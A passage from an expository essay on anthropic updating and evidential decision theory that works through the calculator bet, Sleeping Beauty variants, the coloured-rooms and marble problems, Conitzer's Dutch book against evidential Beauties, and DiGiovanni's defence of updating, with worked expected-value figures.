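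The comment gives the one-sided total as $9,900 if X is true and −$10 if X is false. The second figure appears to be a slip, since ten copies that lose $1,000 each lose $10,000 in total. With X at 99%, the correct expectation is 0.99 × $9,900 − 0.01 × $10,000 = $9,701, so an updating agent still accepts. But the correction turns the policy's ex ante expectation from a gain of $4,945 into a loss, since 0.5 × $9,900 − 0.5 × $10,000 = −$50.

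Switching from the two-sided to the one-sided bet saves the copies $10,000 if X is true and costs them $9,900 in winnings if X is false. Evaluated before the reading, the switch is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $9,900 = $50, which reduces the expected loss from $100 to $50. For an agent that has already updated on its reading, it is worth 0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $9,900 = $9,801, which turns the expected loss into a large gain.

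The commenter is therefore right that the change is an improvement and that an impartial agent should count its fellow bettors. But Christiano agrees about the counting and objects only to the conditioning. The commenter explains why the sum should include the counts, but says little about why it should also include the 99%.

A defender could reply that the agent has already seen its display when it chooses, and should use what it knows. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* makes this argument and finds no principled objection to considering both how likely a world is and how many decisions in that world correlate with one's own. This may be a reason to tolerate the losses, but it doesn't prevent them. If the thousand copies take the commenter's one-sided bet on 100 statements, half of which are true, they win $495,000 and lose $500,000, for a net loss of $5,000.

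## Sleeping Beauty and the coloured rooms

Philosophers had been arguing about a close relative of the calculator bet since 2000, when Adam Elga published the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan, but when she wakes, she cannot tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

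"Halfers" answer one half, because on Sunday Beauty was 50% sure of heads and knew she would wake at least once, so waking tells her nothing new about the coin. "Thirders" answer one third. *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs 2009) explains Elga's argument for this answer, which compares three possible wakings: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, and Tuesday after tails. Beauty cannot tell the two tails wakings apart, so she should find them equally likely. If she learned it was Monday, she should find heads and tails equally likely, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night. All three wakings must then have the same probability.

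SIA gives the thirders' answer, because there are twice as many wakings after tails. SSA gives the halfers' answer if the reference class is all of Beauty's wakings in the experiment. Repeating the experiment many times does not settle the matter. Armstrong (2017) points out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that the answer depends on whether one counts the wakings or the experiments in which Beauty is right. Two thirds of the wakings follow tails, but only half of the tosses land tails. In the calculator bet, the same difference in counting separates the average gain of $880.10 from the average loss of $4,505.

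### How four kinds of Beauty bet

Some philosophers hoped to settle the dispute by asking which belief leads Beauty into bad bets. Arntzenius (2002), in *Reflections on Sleeping Beauty*, pointed out that the answer also depends on her decision theory, and compared her situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Briggs reached the same conclusion by working out the expected utilities instead.

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can bet on tails. She wins $1 if the coin landed tails and loses L dollars if it landed heads. She wants as much money as possible in total, which is a natural goal since both days' winnings go to her. On both days she has the same beliefs, desires and way of deciding, so she is sure she will make the same choice each time.

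If Beauty evaluates a policy of accepting the bet on Sunday, it wins $2 if the coin lands tails, because she bets twice, and loses L if it lands heads. The policy breaks even when 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 × L, so L = 2 and the break-even odds are 2 to 1.

An evidential Beauty who has just woken counts two winning bets if the coin landed tails, while a causal Beauty counts only one. The causal Beauty may be certain that she bets the same way on the other day, but her present choice does not cause that, so she treats the other day's winnings as the same whichever option she chooses now.

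| Agent | Probability of tails on waking | Winning bets counted if tails | Break-even odds | Bets as if heads had probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer with CDT | 1/2 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 1/2 |
| Halfer with EDT | 1/2 | 2 | 2 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Thirder with CDT | 2/3 | 1 | 2 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Thirder with EDT | 2/3 | 2 | 4 to 1 | 1/5 |

A thirder who uses EDT reasons that tails is twice as likely as heads and also pays twice, so she will risk up to $4 to win $1. The second waking raises both the probability she assigns to tails and the number of bets she counts if the coin landed tails. This is the double counting Christiano describes in the calculator bet.

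In Briggs's example, Beauty loses $20 if the coin landed heads and wins $5 at each waking if it landed tails, with a tiny bonus for accepting to break ties. A thirder who follows EDT calculates 2/3 × $10 − 1/3 × $20 = 0, so she accepts because of the bonus. Over 100 experiments, half of them heads, she loses $1,000 and wins only $500, apart from the bonuses. She also turns down good bets on heads. If she were offered a bet at each waking that won $3 on heads and lost $1 on tails, accepting would earn her 50 cents per experiment on average, but she demands at least $4 on heads.

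The two middle agents in the table bet at the best policy's odds, although they disagree about probability and decision theory. Briggs calls these "thirder odds" and gives a general formula for them. For a possible world with N wakings, the formula weights each bet's payoff by the world's ordinary probability times N. A halfer with EDT gets the factor of N by counting bets, while a thirder with CDT gets it from her beliefs. A thirder with EDT gets it from both, so she multiplies the world's ordinary probability by N². If the researchers woke Beauty 99 times after tails and once after heads, the best policy would break even at 99 to 1, but the thirder with EDT would accept 9,801 to 1, as in the calculator bet.

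It is therefore hard to infer Beauty's beliefs from her bets. A halfer who follows EDT can bet at 2 to 1 and still expect to find the coin heads up half the time when she leaves the room. Armstrong similarly notes that an evidential agent using SSA generally makes the same decisions as a causal agent using SIA, so we cannot tell from an agent's decisions alone which of these combinations it uses.

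### Why the halfer's answer is not enough

Briggs concludes that evidential decision theorists should be halfers and causal decision theorists should be thirders. On this view, a thirder who follows EDT bets badly because her belief doesn't suit her decision theory. Someone who already rejects thirding could go further and say that the 4 to 1 odds come from a false belief about the coin. The Sleeping Beauty case alone cannot refute this, since philosophers still disagree about what Beauty should believe.

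But halfing works only while Beauty has the same information at every waking, as *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* explains. In a variant called Technicolor Beauty, she finds a sheet of coloured paper when she wakes. A second fair coin decides whether the paper is red on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the other way round. Suppose she sees red. Under the usual form of the halfer's rule, she discards only the possible worlds in which she never wakes to red paper. Of the four equally likely combinations of the two coins, this rules out only heads with blue on Monday. Two of the remaining three are tails, so the halfer now gives heads a probability of 1/3.

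If this halfer follows EDT and thinks she would choose the same with blue paper, she counts two winning bets after tails and accepts odds of 4 to 1. The colour has no bearing on how the first coin landed, but it has made her bet like a thirder with EDT. (Some halfers reject the usual rule for this reason and want one that keeps heads at 1/2.)

According to Conitzer, a causal thirder would say that EDT mistakenly counts the effects of an act several times, and that halfing mistakenly ignores how many wakings a world contains. In the original experiment the two mistakes cancel. They stop cancelling when Beauty's choice is evidence about wakings that she can tell apart from the present one, because her evidential sum still includes those wakings while her beliefs already treat them as different.

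A simpler variant avoids the dispute over how to count wakings. The researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, and ring a bell on Tuesday if it landed heads. Before she listens for the bell, the four combinations of day and coin result are equally likely. If she then hears no bell, she can rule out the combination of heads and Tuesday, so ordinary conditioning gives heads a probability of 1/3. SIA gives the same answer, and so does SSA with all the wakings as its reference class.

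If Beauty can bet on tails whenever there is no bell, she bets twice after tails and once after heads. The best policy still breaks even at 2 to 1, and updating EDT still accepts 4 to 1. But the number of wakings is now the same after heads as after tails, so a rule that favours worlds with more observers can no longer explain the bad odds.

### The coloured rooms

*Outlawing Anthropics* (Yudkowsky 2009) describes a larger case with a fixed number of observers. The result of a "logical coin" depends on the 256th binary digit of π, which the agent has not worked out. If the digit is 1, an experimenter puts 18 copies of the agent in green rooms and two in red rooms. If it is 0, the experimenter puts two in green rooms and 18 in red. Yudkowsky thinks a copy that wakes in a green room could defensibly give a probability of either 50% or 90% to the digit being 1, and asks what happens if it chooses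 90%.

The experimenter now asks every copy in a green room the same question. If they all say yes, he will pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. The copies care about one another's money, and a penalty for conflicting answers helps them coordinate.

If the digit is 1, a unanimous yes brings in 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12. If the digit is 0, it costs 18 × $3 − 2 × $1 = $52. A copy that has updated on its green room therefore expects a gain of

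0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60,

and says yes. Before the experiment, the same policy has an expected value of

0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20.

Yudkowsky calls this a dynamic inconsistency, because the agent wants its future copies to say no but each of them will want to say yes. Saying yes would break even ex ante if the experimenter instead took $1 from each copy in a red room, but the updated copies would still say yes to losses of up to about $4.56 per red room. Yudkowsky had in mind agents that choose as if they controlled every similar decision process, not followers of EDT. But an evidential agent does the same calculation, because it also expects the other copies to match its answer.

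His first explanation was double counting. The agent seemed to count its green-room friends once when it added up their money and again when it worked out how likely it was to be one of them. He then found a version without money, in which the agents care only about how many paperclips exist. A unanimous yes from the green rooms creates one paperclip if the digit is 1 and destroys three if it is 0. The expected value of a unanimous yes is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 paperclips after updating, but 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 before updating.

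The discrepancy here is the same size as before, although this case seems to tell against double counting as a general diagnosis because the gain is one paperclip however many copies say yes. Waking in a green room is nine times as likely if the digit is 1, so updating multiplies the relative weight of that outcome by nine. With the paperclips, this changes the break-even odds from 1:1 to 9:1. If each copy in a green room instead made its own bet on the digit being 1, the best policy would break even at 9:1 and updating EDT at 81:1, as with a 90% reliable calculator. In both versions, the agent treats its answer as the answer of everyone in a green room, then applies another factor of nine for being in a green room itself.

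Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the agents should divide responsibility for the result. If the digit is 1, each copy in a green room is 1/18 responsible for the new paperclip, and if it is 0, each is half responsible for the three lost paperclips. The sum is then 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1, so the copies refuse. The method works because dividing by 18 or by two cancels the factor of nine. Yudkowsky's first reaction was "Ewwww". It is hard to see why an evidential agent should divide its responsibility. It believes that the whole group will answer as it does, so its answer is equally good evidence of the group's answer whichever digit is right.

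Yudkowsky considered giving up the update, along with other reasoning from one's own place in the world. But he thought this would leave him unable to reject the idea that he was a Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms briefly from random fluctuations, with false memories of a past.

### Marbles instead of copies

A commenter called Psy-Kosh then removed the copies. In *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, he imagines twenty ordinary people who can discuss their strategy in advance. One bucket holds 18 green marbles and two red, and another holds two green and 18 red. A logical coin has already determined which bucket they will use. Each person draws one marble without looking into the bucket and keeps it. Everyone who has drawn a green marble must then answer the experimenter's question, on the same terms as before.

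The figures are still +$5.60 and −$20, but nobody has been copied, created or made to lose their memory. A person who draws a green marble should be 90% sure that the bucket was mostly green, by a simple application of Bayes' theorem. Psy-Kosh argued that if Yudkowsky's case counts against updating on one's own existence, it must also count against ordinary updating about unknown mathematical facts. Someone replied in the thread that this was an extremely good point, and Yudkowsky added to his post that Psy-Kosh had made the problem non-anthropic.

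Updating gives the right result if the rules change slightly. Suppose the experimenter picks one of the twenty people at random and lets that person decide for everyone, but only if their marble is green. The policy of saying yes is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 × $12 − 0.5 × 0.1 × $52 = $2.80 ex ante. This is half the $5.60 that updating gives, because the person picked has a green marble half the time. The policy takes effect nine times as often when the bucket is mostly green, so 90% is the right weight for that case. Under the original rules, everyone with a green marble has to answer. Both buckets contain green marbles, so the policy takes effect equally often with either one.

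Another commenter suggested giving each copy in a green room a separate game with the full payoffs, so that there are 18 games if the digit is 1 and two if it is 0. Before updating, the expected gain from saying yes is 0.5 × 18 × $12 − 0.5 × 2 × $52 = $56. A copy that considers only its own game after updating expects to gain $5.60 and correctly accepts. An evidential agent adds up all the linked games after updating and expects to gain 0.9 × 18 × $12 − 0.1 × 2 × $52 = $184. It also accepts, but it would still accept if the amount taken from each copy in a red room rose to $6, when the policy would lose money on average. This version is closer to the calculator bet, in which every copy has its own bet.

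It also matters that the coin is mathematical. One commenter pointed out that if the coin were quantum and every outcome occurred in some branch, there would be forty future copies, all equally real. An agent that cared about all of them could add up their money across both branches and see that the offer loses money. With a digit of π, only one of the two arrangements exists, so the agent has to weight them by probability.

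### Armstrong's answer

Armstrong tries to find the right decision without first settling what the agent should believe about its own position. He defines a "linking" as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach, such as "we will both give the same answer". A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. An agent that follows his anthropic decision theory accepts such a linking with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility given the linking, using the probabilities an outsider would give to the possible worlds.

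In Sleeping Beauty, Armstrong offers a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails and asks how much Beauty should pay for it at each waking. If the price is x pounds and she cares about the total, buying is worth 0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5x = 1 − 1.5x, so she should buy below £2/3, which corresponds to odds of 2 to 1. If she cares about the average over her wakings, buying is worth 0.5(1 − x) − 0.5x = 0.5 − x, so she should buy only below £0.50. A difference in values can therefore look like a disagreement about probability. A thirder who used EDT and cared about the total would pay up to £0.80, which is too much for either set of values.

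Armstrong's rule also handles the coloured rooms. The copies in green rooms accept that they will all give the same answer, and they keep the digit's probability at 50%. Saying yes then has an expected value of −$20, so they refuse. Whether they care about total or average money makes no difference, because there are twenty copies either way. In the calculator bet, the same rule gives the ordinary odds of 99 to 1.

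However, part of Armstrong's case for setting these probabilities aside is that ordinary arguments for probability fail when there are copies or memory loss. This does not explain why the people with marbles should set aside their 90%, a figure nobody disputes. Armstrong describes his theory as the anthropic version of more general updateless theories. Those theories would cover the marbles too, but they need a justification that does not depend on puzzles about identity.

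### What varies between the possible worlds

The table compares these cases when each observer with the relevant evidence makes a separate bet on the possibility that the evidence favours.

| Case | Number of observers | Observers with the agent's evidence | Best policy | Updating EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping Beauty, for a thirder | 2 if tails, 1 if heads | 2 if tails, 1 if heads | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
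| Sleeping Beauty with a bell | 2 either way | 2 if tails, 1 if heads | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Coloured rooms or marbles | 20 either way | 18 or 2 | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 |
| Calculator bet | 1,000 either way | 990 if X is true, 10 if false | 99 to 1 | 9,801 to 1 |

In the original Sleeping Beauty problem, tails creates an extra waking, so a critic can blame the excessive odds on SIA, the rule that makes worlds with more observers more probable. That explanation doesn't work for the calculator bet, because X changes the share of copies with a given reading but not the number of copies. SIA and the broad form of SSA therefore agree about X, although they disagree about Beauty.

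The halfer's solution is also much harder to accept in the calculator bet. In Sleeping Beauty, it requires a belief that many philosophers already hold. The equivalent in the calculator bet is SSA with the minimal reference class, so someone who wants to keep EDT and fix the betting by changing the agent's beliefs has to say that the agent learns nothing about X from the display.

Psy-Kosh's marble problem had already shown most of this in 2009. But both his problem and Yudkowsky's need an experimenter to bring the participants together and make the result depend on all their answers. In Christiano's case, each copy has an ordinary bet with its own payoff, and if the universe is large enough, nobody has to arrange for the other copies to exist. The same reasoning would then apply to a thermometer or a medical test, under the same conditions as for the calculator.

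## Sure losses, and the defence of updating

So far, the updating agent has lost money only on average. If X is true, the copies that bet on it make money, and an agent that is 99% sure of X may not care that the bet looked terrible when it thought X was 50% likely. The agent can't defend itself this way against a Dutch book, which is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent at the time, that together lose money whatever happens.

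Adding one earlier bet turns the calculator bet into a Dutch book. There are again a thousand copies, and exactly ten have faulty calculators. Before anyone reads a display, a bookmaker offers every copy a bet that loses $1 if X is true and wins $9.99 if X is false. X is still 50% likely, so the copies accept, with an expected total gain of $4,495. They then read their displays, and the bookmaker offers Christiano's bet (win $1 or lose $1,000) to each copy that sees "X is true".

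| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the reading, all copies | −$1,000 | +$9,990 |
| Bet after the reading, copies that see "true" | +$990 | −$10,000 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 |

The bookmaker doesn't need to know whether X is true, only what each copy's display shows.

A copy that left X at 50% after the reading would refuse the second bet and avoid the loss. But evidential agents can't avoid every sure loss by using the minimal reference class, which rules out only the worlds where nobody has their evidence. Conitzer's Dutch book also works against agents who use it.

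### Two Beauties with a joint account

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* appeared in *Synthese* in 2015, although online discussions usually cite it as a 2017 paper. It ends with a version in which nobody loses memories. Two Beauties, White and Black, sleep in separate rooms of those colours. They think alike, cannot communicate, and both want as much money as possible in their joint account.

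Two fair coins determine who wakes on Monday. The first selects White or Black to wake, and the second determines whether the other Beauty wakes too. The probability is 1/4 that only White wakes, 1/4 that only Black wakes, and 1/2 that both do.

In Conitzer's example, each Beauty can pay 10 on Sunday for a ticket that is worth 21 if only one of them wakes. On Monday, each Beauty who wakes can pay 24 for a ticket that is worth 33 if both are awake. If they buy every ticket, their joint account changes as follows.

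| | Only White wakes (1/4) | Both wake (1/2) | Only Black wakes (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday tickets, both Beauties | +22 | −20 | +22 |
| White's Monday ticket | −24 | +9 | no offer |
| Black's Monday ticket | no offer | +9 | −24 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The Sunday tickets are a good buy because their expected value is 0.5 × 22 − 0.5 × 20 = 1. If White wakes on Monday, she can rule out the case in which only Black wakes. Only White waking had a probability of 1/4 and both waking had a probability of 1/2, so she is now 2/3 sure that Black is awake too.

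If White follows EDT, she expects Black to choose as she does. Buying then gains 18 if both are awake and loses 24 if she is alone, so its expected value is

2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 12 − 8 = 4.

She buys the ticket. Black, if awake, does the same calculation and buys one too, so the pair is certain to lose 2. If White followed causal decision theory, she would count only her own ticket, calculate an expected value of 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, and refuse.

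As in the calculator bet, the evidential agent uses one fact twice. White's waking raises the probability that both are awake from 1/2 to 2/3, and she also doubles the gain in that case because Black would be buying too. Each step alone would give break-even odds of 2 to 1, but together they give 4 to 1. Buying the Monday ticket risks 24 to gain 9, or about 2.7 to 1. This is a bad policy, but it looks good to an evidential Beauty who has just woken.

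Conitzer describes the mistake as a selection bias. Black's ticket loses money only when Black wakes alone, and White has just ruled that out. White therefore includes Black's winnings in her sum but never Black's losses. Before anyone wakes, the policy of buying on Monday has an expected value of 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3.

### Why halfers lose too

In the original Sleeping Beauty problem, an evidential agent could avoid the bad odds by being a halfer. But here the minimal reference class gives the same answer as SIA, because White is awake at most once in any possible world. Under either rule, she discards the world in which she sleeps through Monday, which leaves her 2/3 sure that Black is awake.

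A different form of SSA would avoid the sure loss. If the reference class contains only the Beauties who are awake on Monday, White is the whole class when only she is awake and half of it when Black is awake too. This exactly offsets the higher prior of the second case, so her credence stays at 1/2 and she refuses the ticket.

The main version of Conitzer's case closes this loophole. It has one Beauty, who wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and forgets Monday in between. One coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. The bets are the same, and nobody offers her one in a grey room. If she wakes in a white room, three of the four combinations of coins are possible, and each includes exactly one waking in a white room. Halfers and thirders should therefore both give each combination a probability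 of 1/3. Two of the three include a black room, so she buys at both wakings and loses 2 overall.

Conitzer included the grey room to block a reply from halfers. In Technicolor Beauty, some halfers avoid the shift to 1/3 by treating the present waking as a random draw from all the wakings in the actual world. Here, that method still gives 1/3 for each combination, because the grey room keeps the number of wakings at two. A halfer could still leave grey wakings out of the reference class. But the only relevant difference between grey rooms and the others is that grey rooms come with no bet, and Conitzer finds it hard to accept that credences should depend on that.

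### The link between white and black rooms

The Dutch book works only if White's choice is evidence about Black's, even though the two see different colours. An evidential White who treats Black's choice as fixed refuses the bet, just as a causal agent would.

Conitzer finds this way out unappealing. He imagines a brain scan showing that the colour of a room has no influence on how Beauty decides. It would then be absurd for her to treat her choice in a white room as irrelevant to her choice in a black one. Even without the scan, he thinks it is natural to assume by default that the two choices are linked. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right as well, unless we know of a relevant difference, such as poor hearing in one ear.

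The link doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose White's buying, compared with her refusing, raises the probability that Black buys by c. If both are awake, White's choice is worth 9 × (1 + c) on average, so the expected value is 2/3 × 9 × (1 + c) − 8 = 6c − 2, which is positive whenever c is above 1/3. A bookmaker can exploit an even weaker link by changing the stakes, because White's break-even odds are 2 × (1 + c) to 1 and anything above 2 to 1 makes a sure loss possible.

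Some results in favour of evidential agents avoid the problem by assuming there is no such link. A comment on *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016), a post about updateless decision theory, argues that for an agent with no memory, the best ex ante policy is always consistent with EDT plus SSA. The comment's formula changes the agent's action for one observation at a time, so White would treat Black's choice as fixed.

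### Whether the bets are fair

A Dutch book proves little if the bookmaker knows more than the agent. Conitzer gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a ticket worth 30 on heads. On Monday, she pays 20 for a ticket worth 30 on tails, because as a thirder she is 2/3 sure of tails. She loses 5 however the coin lands. But the bookmaker has to know that it is Monday. Otherwise he might sell her the second ticket twice after tails and lose money. If Beauty knew that he sold it only on Mondays, she could infer the day from the offer, so she would go back to 50% on tails and refuse.

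Conitzer's bets pass this test. Each Beauty can have her own bookmaker, who sleeps and wakes when she does and shares a joint account with the other bookmaker, so she learns nothing new from an offer. She can know the bookmakers' whole plan in advance and still buy every ticket. Conitzer takes this as perhaps the best sign that something is wrong with her reasoning.

Conitzer is more cautious about the two Beauties than about the single one. Several rational people can together produce a result they all dislike, as in the prisoner's dilemma, although the prisoners want different things and the two Beauties want exactly the same thing. He also notes that his argument doesn't seem to cover cases where a choice is evidence about something other than a similar decision, such as a predictor's forecast. He suggests that EDT's defenders might retreat to those cases, though he doubts they could do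 so coherently.

Causal agents can suffer sure losses too. *Simple Dutch books versus Sleeping Beauty halfers* describes a causal halfer who becomes 2/3 sure of heads on learning that it is Monday. On Sunday, she accepts a bet that loses $14 on heads and wins $16 on tails. On Monday, after learning the day, she accepts one that wins $11 on heads and loses $19 on tails. She loses $3 either way. The post argues that a causal thirder is safe from such books in "additive" games, where she need not coordinate with her other wakings. This argument relies on Conitzer's companion paper on self-locating beliefs, *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* A sure loss therefore counts against a combination of beliefs and decision theory, and further argument is needed to determine which is at fault.

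### The "buy and copy" plan

One commenter on *EDT with updating double counts* describes a plan he finds even less appealing than the calculator bet. An agent cares only about how much money a certain charity receives. It can give the charity $10 now, or spend the $10 on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. It can also cheaply make up to 1,000 copies of itself in any state of mind it likes.

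Under the "buy and copy" plan, the agent buys the ticket. If it loses, it makes no copies. If it wins, it gives the $100 to the charity and then makes 1,000 copies of itself in the state of mind it had when deciding whether to commit to the plan.

If the agent commits, it can no longer be sure that it is the original. It might be one of the copies that exist only after a win. SIA multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of observers in the agent's present state of mind:

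- A win has a weight of 0.01 × 1,001 = 10.01.
- A loss has a weight of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99.

The probability of a win, given that the agent commits to the plan, is therefore 10.01 / 11, or 91%. The expected donation is $91, compared with $10 for donating the money directly, so an agent that combines SIA with EDT prefers the plan. With only ten copies the plan is worth exactly $10, and with more than ten the agent prefers it.

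But making copies after the draw cannot improve the ticket's chances. If a hundred separate agents follow the plan, they spend $1,000 on tickets, and on average one of them wins. The charity receives $100 instead of $1,000, or $1 per agent instead of $10. The $91 is an average over all 1,100 thinkers who ever consider the plan, and 1,001 of them are in the one case where the ticket won. Like the $880.10 in the calculator bet, this average counts the same prize once for every copy.

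Unlike in the calculator bet, the agent here isn't adding up anyone else's winnings, because the charity receives only one prize however many copies there are. The trouble arises because committing to the plan is evidence that the agent is in a world with a win. A causal agent would refuse the plan even if it accepted SIA, because its decision doesn't affect the draw.

"Buy and copy" also depends on SIA, which favours worlds with more observers. Under the minimal reference class, the probability of a win stays at 1% and the plan is worth $1. The calculator bet doesn't need SIA, so a reader could reject SIA because of "buy and copy" and still condition on the display in the ordinary way. The commenter has since added that a similar scheme, combined with a Dutch book, works against SSA with EDT.

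### DiGiovanni's defence

Anthony DiGiovanni replies to objections of this kind in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024). By "anthropic updating" he means using SIA, or SSA with a broad reference class, so his agent is 99% sure of X after the reading.

DiGiovanni begins by asking when the agent makes its decision. An EDT agent picks the best available act, and its options may include binding itself in advance. Before the experiment, White and Black have nothing to update on. If they can commit on Sunday, they see that buying every ticket costs them 2 and that buying only the Sunday tickets has an expected value of 1. They bind themselves to refuse to buy on Monday, so nobody can exploit them.

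If they cannot bind themselves, White faces a new decision when she wakes. She is 2/3 sure that Black is awake, and by her estimate buying has an expected value of 4. She can't change what she did on Sunday, and she can now rule out the possibility that only Black would wake. DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to choose as if she were still in Sunday's position. Together, the bets are a sure loss, but he denies that this makes the Monday decision a mistake.

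This commits him to some odd behaviour in the calculator bet. Before the thousand copies look at their displays, each would pay up to about $4.50 for a device that stops them all from accepting Christiano's bet. A copy that then saw "X is true" would pay up to about 90 cents to get rid of the device, if it expected everyone with that reading to pay the same. DiGiovanni can accept this, because the agent has different information at the two times. But someone who thinks a rational agent should carry out its own best plan will see the second payment as a fault.

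The philosopher Brian Hedden defended a similar position earlier, in *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012). He argues that theories of practical rationality should evaluate decisions, and uses this idea to rebut Dutch book arguments that depend on how a rational agent will behave over time. DiGiovanni cites Hedden's later work on "time-slice rationality" as a precedent.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), a study of games whose players forget things, takes the opposite side. It argues that the ex ante standpoint suits AI systems and teams better, because such an agent should care about how its actions affect the result of the whole game. Copies that care equally about one another's money are very much like a team. The paper also mentions a technical advantage. A player reasoning from within the game would need beliefs about situations that its own plan never reaches, and reasoning ex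 ante avoids this.

The commitment reply is less helpful against "buy and copy", where the bad choice is itself a commitment. An earlier self, in a state of mind that nobody plans to copy, would value the plan at $1 and could forbid it. An agent that first thinks of the plan when it is already in the state it would copy doesn't have that chance. DiGiovanni discusses such schemes in a footnote, calling them "managing the anthropic news". He agrees that they are counterintuitive but compares them to older counterexamples to EDT, such as a case where a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, so smoking is evidence of cancer but does not cause it. He thinks that defenders of EDT have good reasons to accept the odd verdicts in those cases, and that the copying schemes raise no new kind of problem.

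### Beliefs that answer to evidence

DiGiovanni traces the objections to an assumption he calls pragmatism. On this view, a rule for updating is reasonable only if the agent actually chooses by it and the resulting choices meet attractive standards, such as immunity to Dutch books. Pragmatists also think there is no independent reason to prefer one such rule over another.

Christiano comes close to saying this. He thinks the basic justification for updating is about decisions, and that the familiar arguments for it constrain only how one should bet, or perhaps what one should expect to see next. If "belief" means the odds at which an agent would bet, then beliefs are an output of EDT and cannot also be an input to it.

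In DiGiovanni's view, an agent first works out how confident it is in claims about the world, checks this against principles of good reasoning, and then acts. He asks whether a person who faced only one decision in their whole life, with no Dutch books and no long run, would have no reason to believe one thing rather than another. He also points out that Christiano uses principles such as simplicity to choose a prior. It is unclear why such principles should guide the choice of prior but not how to update it.

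DiGiovanni next considers what would follow if beliefs did depend on betting. Consider a copy that sees "X is true". If it cares only about its own money, it needs to be 99% sure of X to bet well. If it cares about all the copies and follows EDT, it needs to stay at 50%. It would then have to change its opinion about quadratic residues whenever it started or stopped caring about the other copies' money. An agent unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct would have to adjust its opinion of X to match its confidence in each theory. DiGiovanni knows of no other subject where beliefs should follow values in this way, and he has a point, because the calculator works the same way however generous its reader is.

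DiGiovanni also gives a direct argument for updating. Suppose that "I" refers to a first-person perspective, which is equally likely to belong to any observer in a given world if one has no further information. The chance of having certain evidence is then the share of observers who have it. If X is true, 990 of the thousand copies see "true", so the chance of seeing it is 99%. Whether this leads to SSA or SIA depends on how likely one was to exist at all. If one was certain to exist in any suitable world, the result is SSA with a broad reference class. If one's chance of existing rises with the number of observers, the result is SIA. He grants that the minimal rule has some merit, since one could say that "I" could only have been this particular person.

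### Agents that do not update

DiGiovanni also argues that giving up the update doesn't reliably prevent bad bets. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) prove that EDT with the minimal reference class is ex ante optimal, and they give a Dutch book against EDT with a broad reference class. As DiGiovanni understands it, the proof requires that other agents act exactly as the agent does if and only if they are in exactly its epistemic situation, and that the agent care about their payoffs as much as its own.

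White and Black violate the first condition, because they act alike on different evidence. DiGiovanni adapts an example from Joe Carlsmith to show what happens when other conditions fail. Ten people stand in separate cubicles. God picks one of them at random and tosses a fair coin. On heads, only that person gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Everyone with a red jacket can take a bet that wins $(1 + C) on heads and loses $1 on tails.

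Let C be 4, so that the bet wins $5 or loses $1. A woman finds that she has a red jacket. Ordinary conditioning gives heads a probability of 1/11, because she would probably have had no jacket if the coin had landed heads. Under the minimal rule, she stays at 1/2, because somebody has a red jacket however the coin lands. If she cares only about her own money, she expects to gain 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = $2 and accepts. Before the toss, a policy of accepting whenever she had a red jacket was worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25 to her.

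If she cared about all ten people and was sure they would choose alike, she would calculate an expected value of 0.5 × $5 − 0.5 × $10 = −$2.50 and correctly refuse. She would bet badly if she were selfish, or if she cared about everyone but thought their choices were only weakly linked to hers. Not updating therefore gives good results only when the agent cares enough about the others, and their choices are linked closely enough to its own, to make up for the missing update.

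This is a good reply to anyone who claims that ex ante success shows that the minimal rule is the correct theory of belief. It is less effective against someone who only advises impartial evidential agents to choose by their prior, since that advice need not be a claim about what those agents should believe.

### Must odds match credences?

The mismatch between the agent's odds, 9,801 to 1, and its 99% credence is not by itself a sign of error, as the example of the gambler with the doubled winnings showed. The complaint about double counting can sound like an objection to this mismatch, but an evidential agent whose one choice settles many bets has no reason to expect its odds to equal its credence.

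This also weakens the step from a Dutch book to a conclusion about belief. The philosopher Schwarz explains that the Dutch book theorem assumes that an agent will pay up to its credence, in dollars, for a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true. He finds it hard to get from the theorem to a rule about what to believe, and knows of no satisfactory statement of the argument. For an impartial evidential agent with copies, even the theorem's assumption about betting is false. White's odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a credence of 4/5, but she is only 2/3 sure that Black is awake.

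So DiGiovanni is right that an agent's betting odds can differ from its credences. But the gambler's unusual odds are the best response to the terms she faces, and she breaks even over many tosses if she bets at her limit. In the calculator bet, the copies that bet at 9,801 to 1 lose heavily over many statements. The remaining objection is about these losses, and it would be just as strong if the agent's odds matched its credence.

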